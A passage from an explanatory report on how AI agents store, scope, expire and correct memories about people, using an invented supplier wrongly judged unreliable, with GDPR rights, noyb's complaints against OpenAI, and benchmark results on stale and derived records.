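| 15 | On request, a copy of the data, its purposes and recipients, and any available information about its source | She could see the verdict and learn that it came from the order logs |
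| 16 | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | She could have the strike added |
| 18 | Limits on use while the company checks data whose accuracy the person disputes | The company could store the verdict but generally not use it |
| 19 | Notice to recipients of a correction, erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | A sister company that had received the verdict would learn of the change |

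The company normally has a month to respond and must give reasons if it refuses. The law is weaker on the other two steps. It requires companies to give people general information about the data they hold, with exceptions, but not to alert them to each new record. It also does not generally require a separate reviewer. Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but the purchasing company could argue that it doesn't apply because the manager made the final choice.

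It is less clear whether a conclusion can be inaccurate in the legal sense. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are personal data about the candidate. But the candidate could not use the right to correction to change wrong answers, because an exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. The purchasing company might similarly argue that "Brandt is unreliable" accurately records the agent's assessment in March.

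Brandt could reply that the agent uses the sentence as a fact about her, and that it is wrong when used that way. Which argument would win is unclear. She would probably have more success asking the company to complete the record, because nobody disputes that her deliveries were late, and the record plainly leaves out why.

### Accuracy complaints against AI developers

The best-known accuracy complaints concern what a model generates rather than what an agent stores. In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's account in The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the information and said that correction was not possible. Noyb also reports in *ChatGPT provides false information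 about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) that the company could not say where the data came from.

A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, is about a far more serious error, ChatGPT's false claim that a user had murdered two of his children. OpenAI warns users that answers may be inaccurate, and noyb (2025) treats this warning as an admission that the model cannot meet the accuracy requirement of Article 5(1)(d). In the complaint, noyb acknowledges that a newer model with web search may be less likely to repeat the claim. By June 2025, the Irish authority had taken the lead in the case, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

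These complaints therefore don't yet make clear how accurate a developer must be. They also raise a technical difficulty that hardly applies to stored memories. When a model generates a false statement from its weights, the developer has no single entry to correct, whereas the company can find and edit a stored line such as "Brandt is unreliable". An inferred profile falls between these two cases, because the company can edit the text but the system may write it again.

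Brandt's main difficulty is knowing whom to ask. Nothing in the September refusal suggested that an agent had kept a verdict on her, and she may have had similar refusals from a dozen other companies. She could send an access request to each company, but few sole traders would. It would also be impractical for companies to notify every supplier of every record about them, and most people would soon ignore the notices.

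The company could instead give notice when a stored assessment contributes to a refusal. One sentence in the September letter would be enough: "We took into account three late deliveries in March; please tell us if this is wrong or incomplete." Brandt could then have answered with the dates of the port strike, and the shipping company could have confirmed them. This chance to correct the record is a reason to give notice, even though the company might object that it reveals its reasoning and invites arguments.

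## Limits on where and how long a memory applies

When the agent stores a record about Brandt, it can attach two conditions, so the company doesn't have to wait for her to object. The scope lists the users, tasks and circumstances for which the agent may use the record. The expiry is the point after which the agent needs to check the information again. The record "Brandt is unreliable" has neither, so the agent counts it against her in every comparison, no matter what she is selling or how long ago the deliveries were.

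### Scope

Scope has several parts, because a record can suit one user or task and mislead another:

| Condition | What it settles | For the March deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| User | For whom the agent may use the record | The purchasing team, not a sister company |
| Project | Which work the record belongs to | Packaging |
| Task | Which decisions it may affect | Estimating delivery times, not judging price or quality |
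| Authority | What the agent may do because of it | Add a warning to a comparison, but not exclude a supplier |
| Circumstances | The conditions behind the evidence | Orders due in March, cause of the delays unknown |

The confirmation request described earlier limited the record to six months and to delivery times for packaging. If its text also included the other conditions, the record would be too long for a system with a limit like the 20 words in *Memory-R2*, and a model could drop conditions the next time it rewrote the text. Storing the conditions in separate fields is safer because the software can check them before the model receives the record. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for agents that rejoin a team after an absence. A record reaches the agent only if the agent's role permits its use, the record is still valid, it applies to the current task,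 and the system can trace it to a source. It must pass all four tests, whereas in A-MAC a high recency score can make up for poor support.

A memory's scope can also widen after it is stored. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that gives each fact a level, such as one task, one person, a team or the whole organisation. The level determines who can retrieve the fact, and the system can promote facts to wider levels. It also reclassifies events as general knowledge once they recur in three or more sessions. The agent's notes from three supplier comparisons might meet that threshold, although they all rest on the same March deliveries. Widening a memory's scope makes a new claim, so it needs evidence from the wider setting.

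### Keeping a true record out of the prompt

Whether a memory applies also depends on the question. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has correctly recorded that a user has bought and held bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, the record suggests that the assistant can skip the basics. If the user asks what to invest in, the record describes past experience but is no evidence that bitcoin would be a good investment now. If the user wants help with a CV, the record is irrelevant.

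Liu and Ding separate two decisions that most systems leave to the answering model: whether a retrieved record enters the prompt, and how it is arranged and worded there. They call the first decision "admission", but it happens after the record has been admitted to persistent memory, and the record stays in the store whether or not it enters the prompt.

In this method, a model first reads the question and all the retrieved records and classifies each record, for example as a preference or an unverified belief. Fixed code then determines how the assistant may use each record, and leaves some out of the prompt. One version classifies whole records, while the other splits them first, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference that the assistant can follow and a claim about batteries that it shouldn't accept as fact.

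The main test had four tasks with 300 questions each. The table gives the percentage of failures, including for a simpler filter that judged only whether a record was relevant to the question:

| Failure | All retrieved records | Relevance filter | Whole records classified | Split records classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored belief distorts a factual answer | 45.2 | 45.5 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| A preference affects something outside its scope | 33.3 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 25.3 |
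| A memory overrides evidence in the prompt | 91.7 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| The assistant ignores a preference it should use | 14.7 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 20.0 |
| All four tasks | 46.2 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 37.4 |

The largest gain was on factual questions. The assistant answered 75.3% correctly without memory, 56.2% with all the retrieved records and 75.9% with the split version, so the method mostly undid harm the memory had caused. A relevance filter couldn't do this, because a record that biases an answer is usually on topic.

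The relevance filter did at least as well on scope as the two more elaborate methods. Another test changed small details of the situation, such as the person or setting a request concerned. In that test, the split version succeeded 35.6% of the time and a relevance ranking with the same number of records succeeded 32.8%, but the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence for keeping some true records out of the prompt, but little evidence that a model can judge fine limits of scope.

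Liu and Ding also compared two layouts for the records that remained. When both layouts included the same records, the overall failure rates differed by 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Removing records had a clearer effect. In 200 cases where a memory from one area of life could leak into another, the assistant failed 42.5% of the time when every record stayed in the prompt with a note on how much it should count, and 25.0% of the time when the program removed records with low scores. Wording may still matter, because the two layouts were similar and the labels that Zhan and colleagues tested did reduce forbidden actions.

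Both versions of the method made the assistant ignore more preferences that it should have used. The split version also missed both targets set in advance, an overall gain of 10 points and no loss above 3 points in accuracy on any task. A single model wrote all the answers in the main test, and nobody checked the automatic judge's scores on those tasks. With memory removed altogether, the assistant never let a memory override the evidence, but it applied the right preference only 2% of the time.

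### Age, staleness, expiry and supersession

Discussions of old memories often mix four ideas, and any of them can apply to a record without the others:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Time since the agent stored the record | The year Brandt founded her business is an old record and still true |
| Staleness | The world has changed, so the record is no longer true | Brandt moved her warehouse this morning, and yesterday's record of the address is wrong |
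| Expiry | The agent needs a fresh check before using the record | Her phone number has passed its review date but still works |
| Supersession | A newer record has replaced this one | A colleague's mistaken email has replaced her correct address |

A company cares most about whether a memory is stale, but the software can't observe that. It can only read the dates and links in its own store. An expiry date is therefore an estimate of when the chance that a memory is stale becomes too high to ignore.

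### Deriving an expiry time

Suppose a kind of fact changes at a constant rate h. In each short interval dt, a fraction h × dt of the facts that still hold will change. The probability P that a fact still holds after time t then follows dP/dt = −hP, which gives

P(t) = exp(−ht)

The average time until a change is 1/h. If people change jobs every 36 months on average, h is 1/36 per month. The record "Lee is head of logistics at the shipping company" falls below a 90% chance of being true after

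t = 36 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 3.8 months

and below 50% after about 25 months. A company can estimate h from its own data. If it follows 60 contacts for 24 months and sees 40 job changes, h is 40/(60 × 24), or 1/36. It has to count the time of people who haven't changed jobs yet. If it averaged only the jobs that had ended, jobs would look shorter than they are.

The figure of 90% is arbitrary, and a better one is the cost-rule threshold from earlier, c/(b + c), with b for benefit and c for harm. If the record had a probability p₀ of being true when the agent stored it, and a false record does not become true later, the expiry time is

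T = (1/h) × ln(p₀ × (b + c)/c)

With a threshold of 0.8, a job title that was certain at the start lasts 8.0 months, and one that started with a probability of 0.9 lasts 4.2 months. A memory that starts at 0.8 or below has no useful life. This applies to the verdict on Brandt, which had a probability of 0.3 in the invented figures earlier. Expiry protects against facts that stop being true, but it doesn't correct a conclusion that was false from the start.

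The constant rate is a simplification. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) measured how long facts lasted before a different value replaced them, using 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. It fitted a Weibull curve, P(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ), where τ sets the time scale and κ = 1 gives the formula above. κ was below 1 for every group of Wikipedia facts and nine of the ten groups of patient facts, so the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to change soon. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors replace after a planned course. The patient data may partly reflect the simulator's own rules.

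In the job example, suppose κ is 0.5 and the average job still lasts 36 months. Only 63% of new jobs would last 3.8 months, whereas 93% of jobs that had already lasted three years would last another 3.8 months. An agent should therefore store both when it learned a fact and, if it knows, when the fact became true.

### Why one lifetime does not suit every record

*Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that by default halves its confidence in every fact every 30 days, leaving 1/64 of the starting value after six months. The system calculates this reduction when the agent reads the fact and leaves the stored value unchanged. By September, the default would have left almost no confidence in the verdict on Brandt, but also almost none in her tax number.

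Karhade gives the example of a melanoma patient whose file records a genetic mutation from 2021 and a 2023 scan finding that later results have contradicted. A single rate of decay penalises the mutation more than the false scan finding because the mutation is older, even though it is still present and determines which drugs will work. In his tests, a single rate did 18 times worse than ignoring time. Performance recovered when he fitted separate rates to different kinds of facts.

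Sorting facts into broad categories helps only if the facts in each category change at similar rates. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives each category its own half-life, from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity and close relationships. Health facts have a half-life of 12 days, so their weight falls below 0.01% after six months. That might suit a cold but not a peanut allergy, which belongs to the same category. The same type of fact may also last much longer for one user than for another, so *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) lists learning lifetimes from each user's history as a requirement.

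Karhade's alternative is to learn the lifetime from two measurements. Velocity, v, is how often a new observation of something arrives, and volatility, σ, is how much its value changes between observations. The expected shelf life is

τ(v, σ) = exp(θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂σ + θ₃vσ)

where the θ values come from the data. A mutation that a doctor recorded once has low velocity and no volatility, so its shelf life is long. The model can also adjust for the setting, since a blood pressure reading may be good for hours in intensive care and for months in an outpatient clinic. This requires a history of changes, which a purchasing company may have for prices but won't have for a supplier it has met once.

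### A check at expiry instead of renewal by use

Some systems keep a record longer each time the agent retrieves it. *FadeMem* (2026) copies this from human memory, in which recalling something strengthens the memory of it. In a similar design described in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), a fact about the current situation leaves working memory after 46 turns of conversation if the agent never retrieves it, but after 206 turns if it has been retrieved ten times.

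Frequent use is a good reason to keep a record easy to retrieve, but it isn't evidence that the record is true. If each use extended a record's life, an agent that compared suppliers every week would renew its verdict on Brandt every week, even without another delivery to judge. This is the same problem as the rereading loop, except that the record lasts longer instead of being copied.

A new observation from outside the agent's memory is a good reason to renew a stored fact. Karhade restarts the fact's expiry period when a later reading matches the earlier one. For Lee's job title, the new observation could come from a current staff directory or a recent email signature.

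Checking every record on the day it expires would take too much work. An agent that stores 2,000 job titles, each expiring after 3.8 months, would make about 6,300 checks a year. It can instead wait until it needs an expired record, and then look up the answer, ask someone, or do without. An expired note that Lee handles complaints may be good enough for addressing a letter, because a wrong name would do little harm, but the agent shouldn't rely on it when choosing who receives a confidential contract.

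### Allergies and other rare but vital facts

A strict expiry date seems dangerous for a fact that could save a user's life but that they mention only once. Suppose a user tells an assistant about their peanut allergy in January, then asks it in December to order dinner for a group. If searches no longer return the record by then, the assistant has no reason to ask about allergies.

The expiry formula would keep a peanut allergy on record for decades, provided that it includes the costs of mistakes. Suppose remembering a real allergy is worth €10,000 and avoiding peanuts needlessly costs €5. The record is then worth keeping while the probability that the person is still allergic is above 5/10,005, or about 0.05%. Even if such allergies lasted only ten years on average, the probability would stay above that threshold for about 76 years. The amounts are invented, but any plausible ones lead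 to the same conclusion. The danger of deleting the record too early comes from systems that set lifetimes by age or frequency of mention, without counting the cost of a mistake.

Designers have also found simpler protections. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* sets the decay rate to zero for core facts about who a user is, and moves faded records to a searchable archive instead of deleting them. The archive alone would not protect the dinner guest, because the assistant would need a reason to search it. The first version of Liu and Ding's method keeps a constraint in the prompt when its status is unclear, but leaves out an unverified belief. If the same rule were applied to expiry, the assistant would keep avoiding peanuts until someone confirmed that the allergy had gone.

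If an assistant stores a person's allergy under a holiday project, it may not look there when it orders an office lunch. Safety constraints therefore need a wide scope and long retention, but this means a mistaken one affects the person in more situations and for longer. An assistant that inferred an allergy because someone once declined a dessert should ask the person before storing the inference so broadly.

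### Changes that nobody announces

An expiry date is a guess about when a fact will change. Sometimes the agent already has information that implies the change but fails to connect it with the old record. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented scenarios hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. The user never says outright that the old fact is no longer true.

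In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same thing. A user lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The others involve a cascading change, in which news about one thing makes a belief about another false. A user cycles to work and later reports a broken leg. The researchers asked three kinds of question about each scenario. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best ordinary model, and for CUPMem, the researchers' own memory system:

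| Question, using the cyclist as an example | Gemini, same subject | Gemini, cascading | CUPMem, same subject | CUPMem, cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

Gemini scored 55.2% overall, the best of any model at publication, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Gemini usually recognised that a fact was out of date when the question pointed to it, but it often went along with a question that took the old fact for granted. People often ask such questions. For example, a manager might write "since Brandt is always late, who else could we use?" when that is no longer true of Brandt.

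When new information arrives, CUPMem searches for older records it might affect, including records on other subjects, and a model decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one. CUPMem scored 68.0% using GPT-4o mini, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o mini alone. It helped greatly with false premises but less with ordinary requests, on which Gemini did better.

The failures came mainly from steps other than search. For the ordinary requests, LightMem retrieved the new information 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of its answers in those cases were still wrong. When it stored new information, it found the matching old record in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those records as needing an update.

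Some test scenarios require bold inferences. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved. But the user might be on holiday, and a careful assistant would ask, so a low score on such an item does not always indicate a fault.

Later scores are higher, but they come from different versions of the test. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues used only the cascading scenarios and turned them into cases where an agent leaves a team, four others change the plan, and the agent returns. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8% with the TRACE method and 70.3% with the best of the other methods in the main comparison. For Qwen3.5, the scores were 52.3% and 30.0%. TRACE did not consistently improve scores on another test, in which the updates explicitly stated what they replaced.

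These checks use far more tokens than simpler methods. On a subset of the scenarios with Qwen, the simpler methods used about 217,000 tokens per case and scored at most 33.3%. TRACE used about 500,000 and scored 58.9%, and CUPMem used about 2 million and scored 80.6%. A company might accept that much token use for memories about a contract worth millions, but probably not for a note about someone's commute.

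### Valid time and recording time

When the agent does learn of a change, it needs two dates to store it properly. Valid time is the period during which a fact was true in the world. Recording time, which database specialists call transaction time, is the period during which the store contained the fact, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Suppose Brandt raises her price for a box on 1 September, but the agent hears about it only on 12 September:

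| Record | True from | True until | Agent stored it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt charges €0.40 per box | 1 June | 31 August | 10 June |
| Brandt charges €0.45 per box | 1 September | No end known | 12 September |

On 5 September the agent estimates the cost of an order at €0.40 per box. That price is already out of date, but the recording dates show that the agent could not have known this. Without the recording dates, a manager might think the agent had ignored the increase. The valid dates are needed too, because without them the agent would assume the price changed on 12 September and reject a correct invoice from the week before.

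The two dates also protect against errors when updates arrive late. If a colleague forwards a May email in October, a store that orders updates by arrival will replace the September price with the May one. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, delivered updates out of order for 30% of the facts in a test store. The share of searches that returned the right value and nothing misleading fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting the updates by the dates given in them eliminated the drop.

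### Replacing a value by date

Similarity search is a poor way to detect that one record replaces another, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that contradictions were slightly closer to the original statement (an average similarity of 0.812) than rephrasings were (0.800).

His system, MemStrata, uses a ledger instead. It breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service", "port" and "8000". If a new statement has the same subject and relation as an active record but a different value, the system handles the conflict without using a model to judge it. It gives the old record an end date, links it to the new one and stops showing it in searches.

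On four small sets of invented software changes, a model using ordinary search gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases when it had to answer. With MemStrata, the rate was 0% to 3%. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) repeated the test on 130 real changes from GitHub, where the rate was 36% with ordinary search and about zero with MemStrata. MemStrata's ledger added almost nothing to the search time of about 2.1 seconds. Having a model re-sort the results took 18 seconds and did not help.

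Yadav's company sells MemStrata, and two features of the tests favour it. From 707 fixes, he kept only the 130 changes (about 18%) that the system's own extractor could break into the required parts. The old and new statements had no dates, so a model that received both could only guess which was current.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured how much those missing dates matter. He took 892 facts from Wikidata that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team, and tested systems on 468 of them. Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. The table shows how often two models gave the current answer from the top five results:

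| What the search returned | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, with dates | GLM-4.6, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, by similarity | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Same method, newest of the top two first | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| All versions, current one nearly always first | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| The same first result, old versions removed | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

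For each question, the setups in the last two rows returned the same first result, so the old versions further down the list were what lowered one model's score by 65.6 percentage points and the other's by 29.5 when no dates were shown. Printing the year beside each statement nearly closed the gap. A store that keeps reliable dates can therefore get most of the benefit of supersession by showing them to the model, with almost no overhead.

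Telling a weak model which memories are newer does not always stop it from using outdated ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3 14B. The current answers were invented and often contradicted general knowledge, which made the models more likely to choose the outdated ones.

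Murshed also tested working products on 150 of the facts. Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, correctly flagged 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search ignored the flags and put the current version first only 34.7% of the time. Ranking the valid facts first raised this to 83.3%. A system may therefore get no benefit from storing the right dates if its search ignores them.

The hard part of replacing an outdated memory is recognising that two statements concern the same fact. One method in StaleBench matched full names and put the current version first 97.2% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, this fell to 16.9%. Applying a more tolerant name matcher to both the stored statements and the question raised it to 83.1%. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, missing 20% of the matches left an outdated value in 37% of the results, while wrongly merging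 20% of the updates removed the current value for 22.5% of the questions. On LongMemEval, whose conversations do not come with a ready list of facts, the models they tried recognised at most 6.2% of the updates.

Once the matching is right, the rule "the latest statement wins" works well on simple questions. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026), it gave the right answer to 88% of questions about single facts in the longest history, compared with a published 60% for GPT-4o reading the whole text. On questions that required combining several facts, the rule was right 36% of the time and GPT-4o 5%.

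Keeping only the latest statement is wrong when two sources disagree about the present. If a warehouse colleague writes on Monday that Brandt is closing her business and Brandt writes on Tuesday that she isn't, the second message doesn't show that anything changed between the two days. In *StateFuse* (2026), a store that kept only the latest statement hid such contradictions, and its agent acted with false confidence in 40% of cases. Agents that could see both statements and verify them before acting made no such errors.

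The judgment that Brandt is unreliable doesn't fit well in any of these ledgers. An on-time delivery in October can replace the value of "Brandt's latest delivery", but a single delivery can't update "unreliable" in the same way. If the agent closed the "unreliable" record in October, the ledger would show that she had been unreliable from March until then, which was never true.

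## Correcting a memory and everything derived from it

To correct "Brandt is unreliable", the agent must stop using a verdict it never had good grounds for and find everything it derived from that verdict. Suppose the shipping company confirms in November that a port strike delayed all three March deliveries. If the agent only stores this as a new record, a search may still return the old verdict, and the records derived from it stay in use.

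*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) measured the first problem with questions on which a stored memory conflicted with factual evidence. An agent using Mem0 and the small model Qwen3-8B answered 70.0% of questions correctly when the search returned only the evidence, 36.4% when it returned both and 6.5% when it returned only the memory. These three groups of questions may have differed in difficulty, because the search results determined which questions fell into each. With LightMem, the search returned only the conflicting memory in 89.0% of cases, and the agent got none of those right. On a related task, where the agent had to choose the memory that was still valid, asking it "Are you sure?" lowered its scores further.

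*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the second problem by deleting source records, correcting them or making them out of date in six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records stayed available, and 92.4% to 99.7% of later actions used invalidated information. None of the six systems has a feature for tracing derived records, so these figures describe memory systems that lack one.

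### Overwriting, supersession, retraction and deletion

A system can change an old record in four ways:

| Operation | What happens to the old record | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | A new value takes its place and no history remains | A typing error in an address |
| Supersession | It stays as history, with a link to its replacement | Brandt raised her price on 1 September |
| Retraction | It stays for inspection, but the agent stops using it | The agent had no good reason to call Brandt unreliable |
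| Deletion | The system removes the content, including copies and derived records | Someone is entitled to have the content erased |

Superseding a record usually implies that it was once true. Retracting it doesn't imply that, or that the opposite is true. Once the agent knows about the strike, it should have no verdict on whether Brandt is reliable. Replacing "unreliable" with "reliable" would be another claim without evidence.

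Overwriting old memories makes it harder to answer later questions about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared six ways of handling outdated memories. Accuracy on questions about earlier facts was 42% when a model rewrote old memories in place, and 95% to 100% with the other five methods.

### What falls and what stays

Ten on-time deliveries would be evidence against the claim that Brandt is unreliable, and could justify the opposite conclusion. The strike shows only that the late deliveries were a poor reason for the claim. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind of evidence a rebutting defeater and the second an undercutting defeater.

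Suppose the agent has derived a rule from its verdict, and a budget forecast from the rule and a price list. The company expects to need 40,000 boxes for urgent orders next year, and another supplier charges €0.55 per box. The last column adds one fact, that Brandt needs three weeks' notice for any order:

| Record | What it rests on | Once the strike is known | If Brandt also needs three weeks' notice |
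|---|---|---|---|
| Three March deliveries were late | Order logs | Stays | Stays |
| Brandt is unreliable | The late deliveries | Falls | Falls |
| Avoid Brandt for urgent orders | The verdict | Falls | Stays, for the new reason |
| The other supplier charges €0.55 per box | Price list | Stays | Stays |
| Urgent orders will cost €22,000 | The rule and the price | Falls | Stays |

The record of the late deliveries stays, because they were late whatever the cause. The forecast must be withdrawn even though the price is still right, because it also depends on the rule. The agent can't just replace it with €18,000, which is what the boxes would cost at Brandt's price of €0.45, because nobody has decided to give her the urgent orders.

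The notice period still justifies the rule but not the verdict, since needing notice doesn't make a supplier unreliable. If a sister company had separately recorded missed deadlines in June, after the strike, the verdict would still have some support and might be kept too, but with less confidence. Suppose the March deliveries alone justify a confidence of 0.6 and the June ones 0.5. If the two are independent, the formula from the section on sources gives a combined confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Withdrawing the March evidence leaves 0.5, well below the threshold of 0.8 derived earlier for storing this verdict.

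### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that does this kind of bookkeeping by storing each belief with its justifications. A belief is "in" if it has at least one valid justification, and "out" otherwise. The program has no accepted reason for an "out" belief, but the belief may still be true.

Doyle's main type of justification has two lists of beliefs and is valid when every belief on the first list is in and every belief on the second is out. For the verdict on Brandt, the first list would contain "three March deliveries were late" and the second "something outside Brandt's control caused the delays". When the agent learns of the strike, the belief on the second list comes in and the justification fails. The program then checks whether each belief that depends on the verdict has another valid justification. The table shows the results.

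Doyle's program works with one set of current beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) instead labels each belief with every smallest set of assumptions from which it follows. Let N be the assumption that nothing outside Brandt's control caused the delays, W that she needs three weeks' notice, and P that the price list is current. If the program treats the delivery logs as given, the labels are:

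- Brandt is unreliable: {N}
- Avoid Brandt for urgent orders: {N} or {W}
- Urgent orders will cost €22,000: {N, P} or {W, P}

The strike rules out N, so the program removes every set of assumptions that contains it. The verdict has no sets left, while the rule and the forecast each have one. Keeping these sets makes it easy to compare what the agent would believe under different assumptions, but n assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ sets, so the labels can become very large.

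### Minimal change

Logicians asked what any reasonable change of belief should look like. In *On the Logic of Theory Change*, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985) set out the AGM theory, later named after their initials. Its guiding idea is to give up no more than necessary. An agent can add a belief (expansion), give one up without accepting its opposite (contraction, which the news of the strike calls for), or add one and remove whatever contradicts it (revision).

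Suppose the agent believes that three deliveries were late and that any supplier with three late deliveries is unreliable. Together these beliefs imply the verdict, so the agent can't give up the verdict and keep both. The theory starts with every largest set of the agent's beliefs that doesn't imply the verdict. A selection function picks the best of these sets, and the agent keeps the beliefs that the chosen sets share. Logic alone doesn't determine whether to drop the delivery dates or the general rule. The selection function has to favour keeping the dates because of what the agent knows about the strike.

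AGM theory also does not record which beliefs were the reasons for others. It allows an agent to give up "Brandt is unreliable" and keep "avoid Brandt for urgent orders", because the second belief doesn't logically imply the first. This change would be minimal but wrong for a purchasing agent. The agent also needs Doyle's justifications, so that it drops a belief when no reason for it remains.

### Following the links in an agent's memory

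PACMI applies truth maintenance to records written in ordinary language. It stores memories in a graph whose links show which record supports or feeds into which. When new evidence arrives, it works in four steps:

1. It ranks up to six existing records that the evidence might affect.
2. A model classifies how the evidence relates to each one, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated.
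3. The program marks a directly replaced record as superseded and follows its outgoing links. A record that it supported becomes "needs verification", and a record that used the result becomes "historical only".
4. Retrieval favours active records for questions about the present and old ones for questions about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume an outdated fact.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 invented cases with three questions each. PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The check for outdated assumptions contributed most. Without it, errors on the 100 questions containing such an assumption rose from 3 to 50. When the researchers instead stopped PACMI from following links, errors on all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the answering model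 usually received the new evidence anyway.

The researchers also supplied the links themselves. Every record downstream of the change was supposed to lose its active status, so the reported false invalidation rate of zero doesn't show whether PACMI would keep a record active if a second reason supported it. Its published algorithm has no step that checks for a second reason.

The strike also exposes a gap in the design, because it neither updates nor contradicts the record of three late deliveries. New evidence can't target the verdict directly either, because PACMI treats a record that rests on another memory as downstream. The program would therefore have no starting point and would leave all five records active. A simple repair is to store the assumption behind the verdict, "nothing outside Brandt's control caused the delays", as a separate record with its own link. The strike contradicts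 that record, and the program can follow the links from there. However, the agent would have to write down the assumption in March, when it may not notice that it is making one.

### Recording reasons when they are in view

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a model extract the links instead. They study agents that publish software and other products after checking that every dependency is valid. In one case, the agent checks a library called grouse, which relies on a model signed with a key called onyx, and stores that the library passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. When the user then asks the agent to publish grouse, the memory search returns the old pass and nothing about the key.

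When an agent reaches a verdict, the reasons for it are usually in view, but the news that invalidates it may arrive months later and mention only the key. The system, Tether, therefore has the model add a field to the verdict listing the exact versions it rests on. Before showing the verdict again, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything at the end of a chain has failed, has no settled result or has a newer version on record, the program shows the verdict as unsettled and the agent has to check again.

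In the main test, the agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and handled 1,364 products that had a failure somewhere upstream. It published 844 of them (62%) with ordinary fact records and four (0.3%) with Tether. With Tether, it also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the stored passes that were still valid, in every case because a newer version of some component existed. These false withdrawals never led to an unsafe publication, but they required extra checks, which recur because a successful new check doesn't clear the trigger.

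The results depend on which model writes the links and when the user explains the dependencies. The agent published 9.4% of the affected products when the user explained the dependencies in a session before the verdict, and 22.1% when the explanation came after it. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, the rate was 30% even when the explanation and verdict came together. The researchers conclude that if the links are incomplete, an agent should still check everything when even one failure would be unacceptable.

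### Records with a second reason

In Tether's setting, a product passes only if every component passes, so one failure is enough to withdraw the verdict. But a belief often needs only one good reason. For example, Brandt needs three weeks' notice, which is reason enough to keep "Avoid Brandt for urgent orders" even after the system withdraws the verdict.

Language models have difficulty working out from text alone which conclusions still hold after a correction. Arya (2026) wrote criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for the *RECON* benchmark. One task was to decide which conclusions lost their support after an event such as the retraction of a witness statement, and which still had independent evidence. The best model reading a whole file scored 0.36 out of 1 on this task, and the best memory product, Supermemory, scored 0.71. The models tested included GPT-5.1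 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better. Across the whole benchmark, the majority of three human annotators matched the answer key only 86.3% of the time.

A program can make the same decision if it has the links. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a memory someone has already identified as faulty. The method collects everything that depends on that memory, then keeps any claim or plan that also cites a source outside the affected group. It reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

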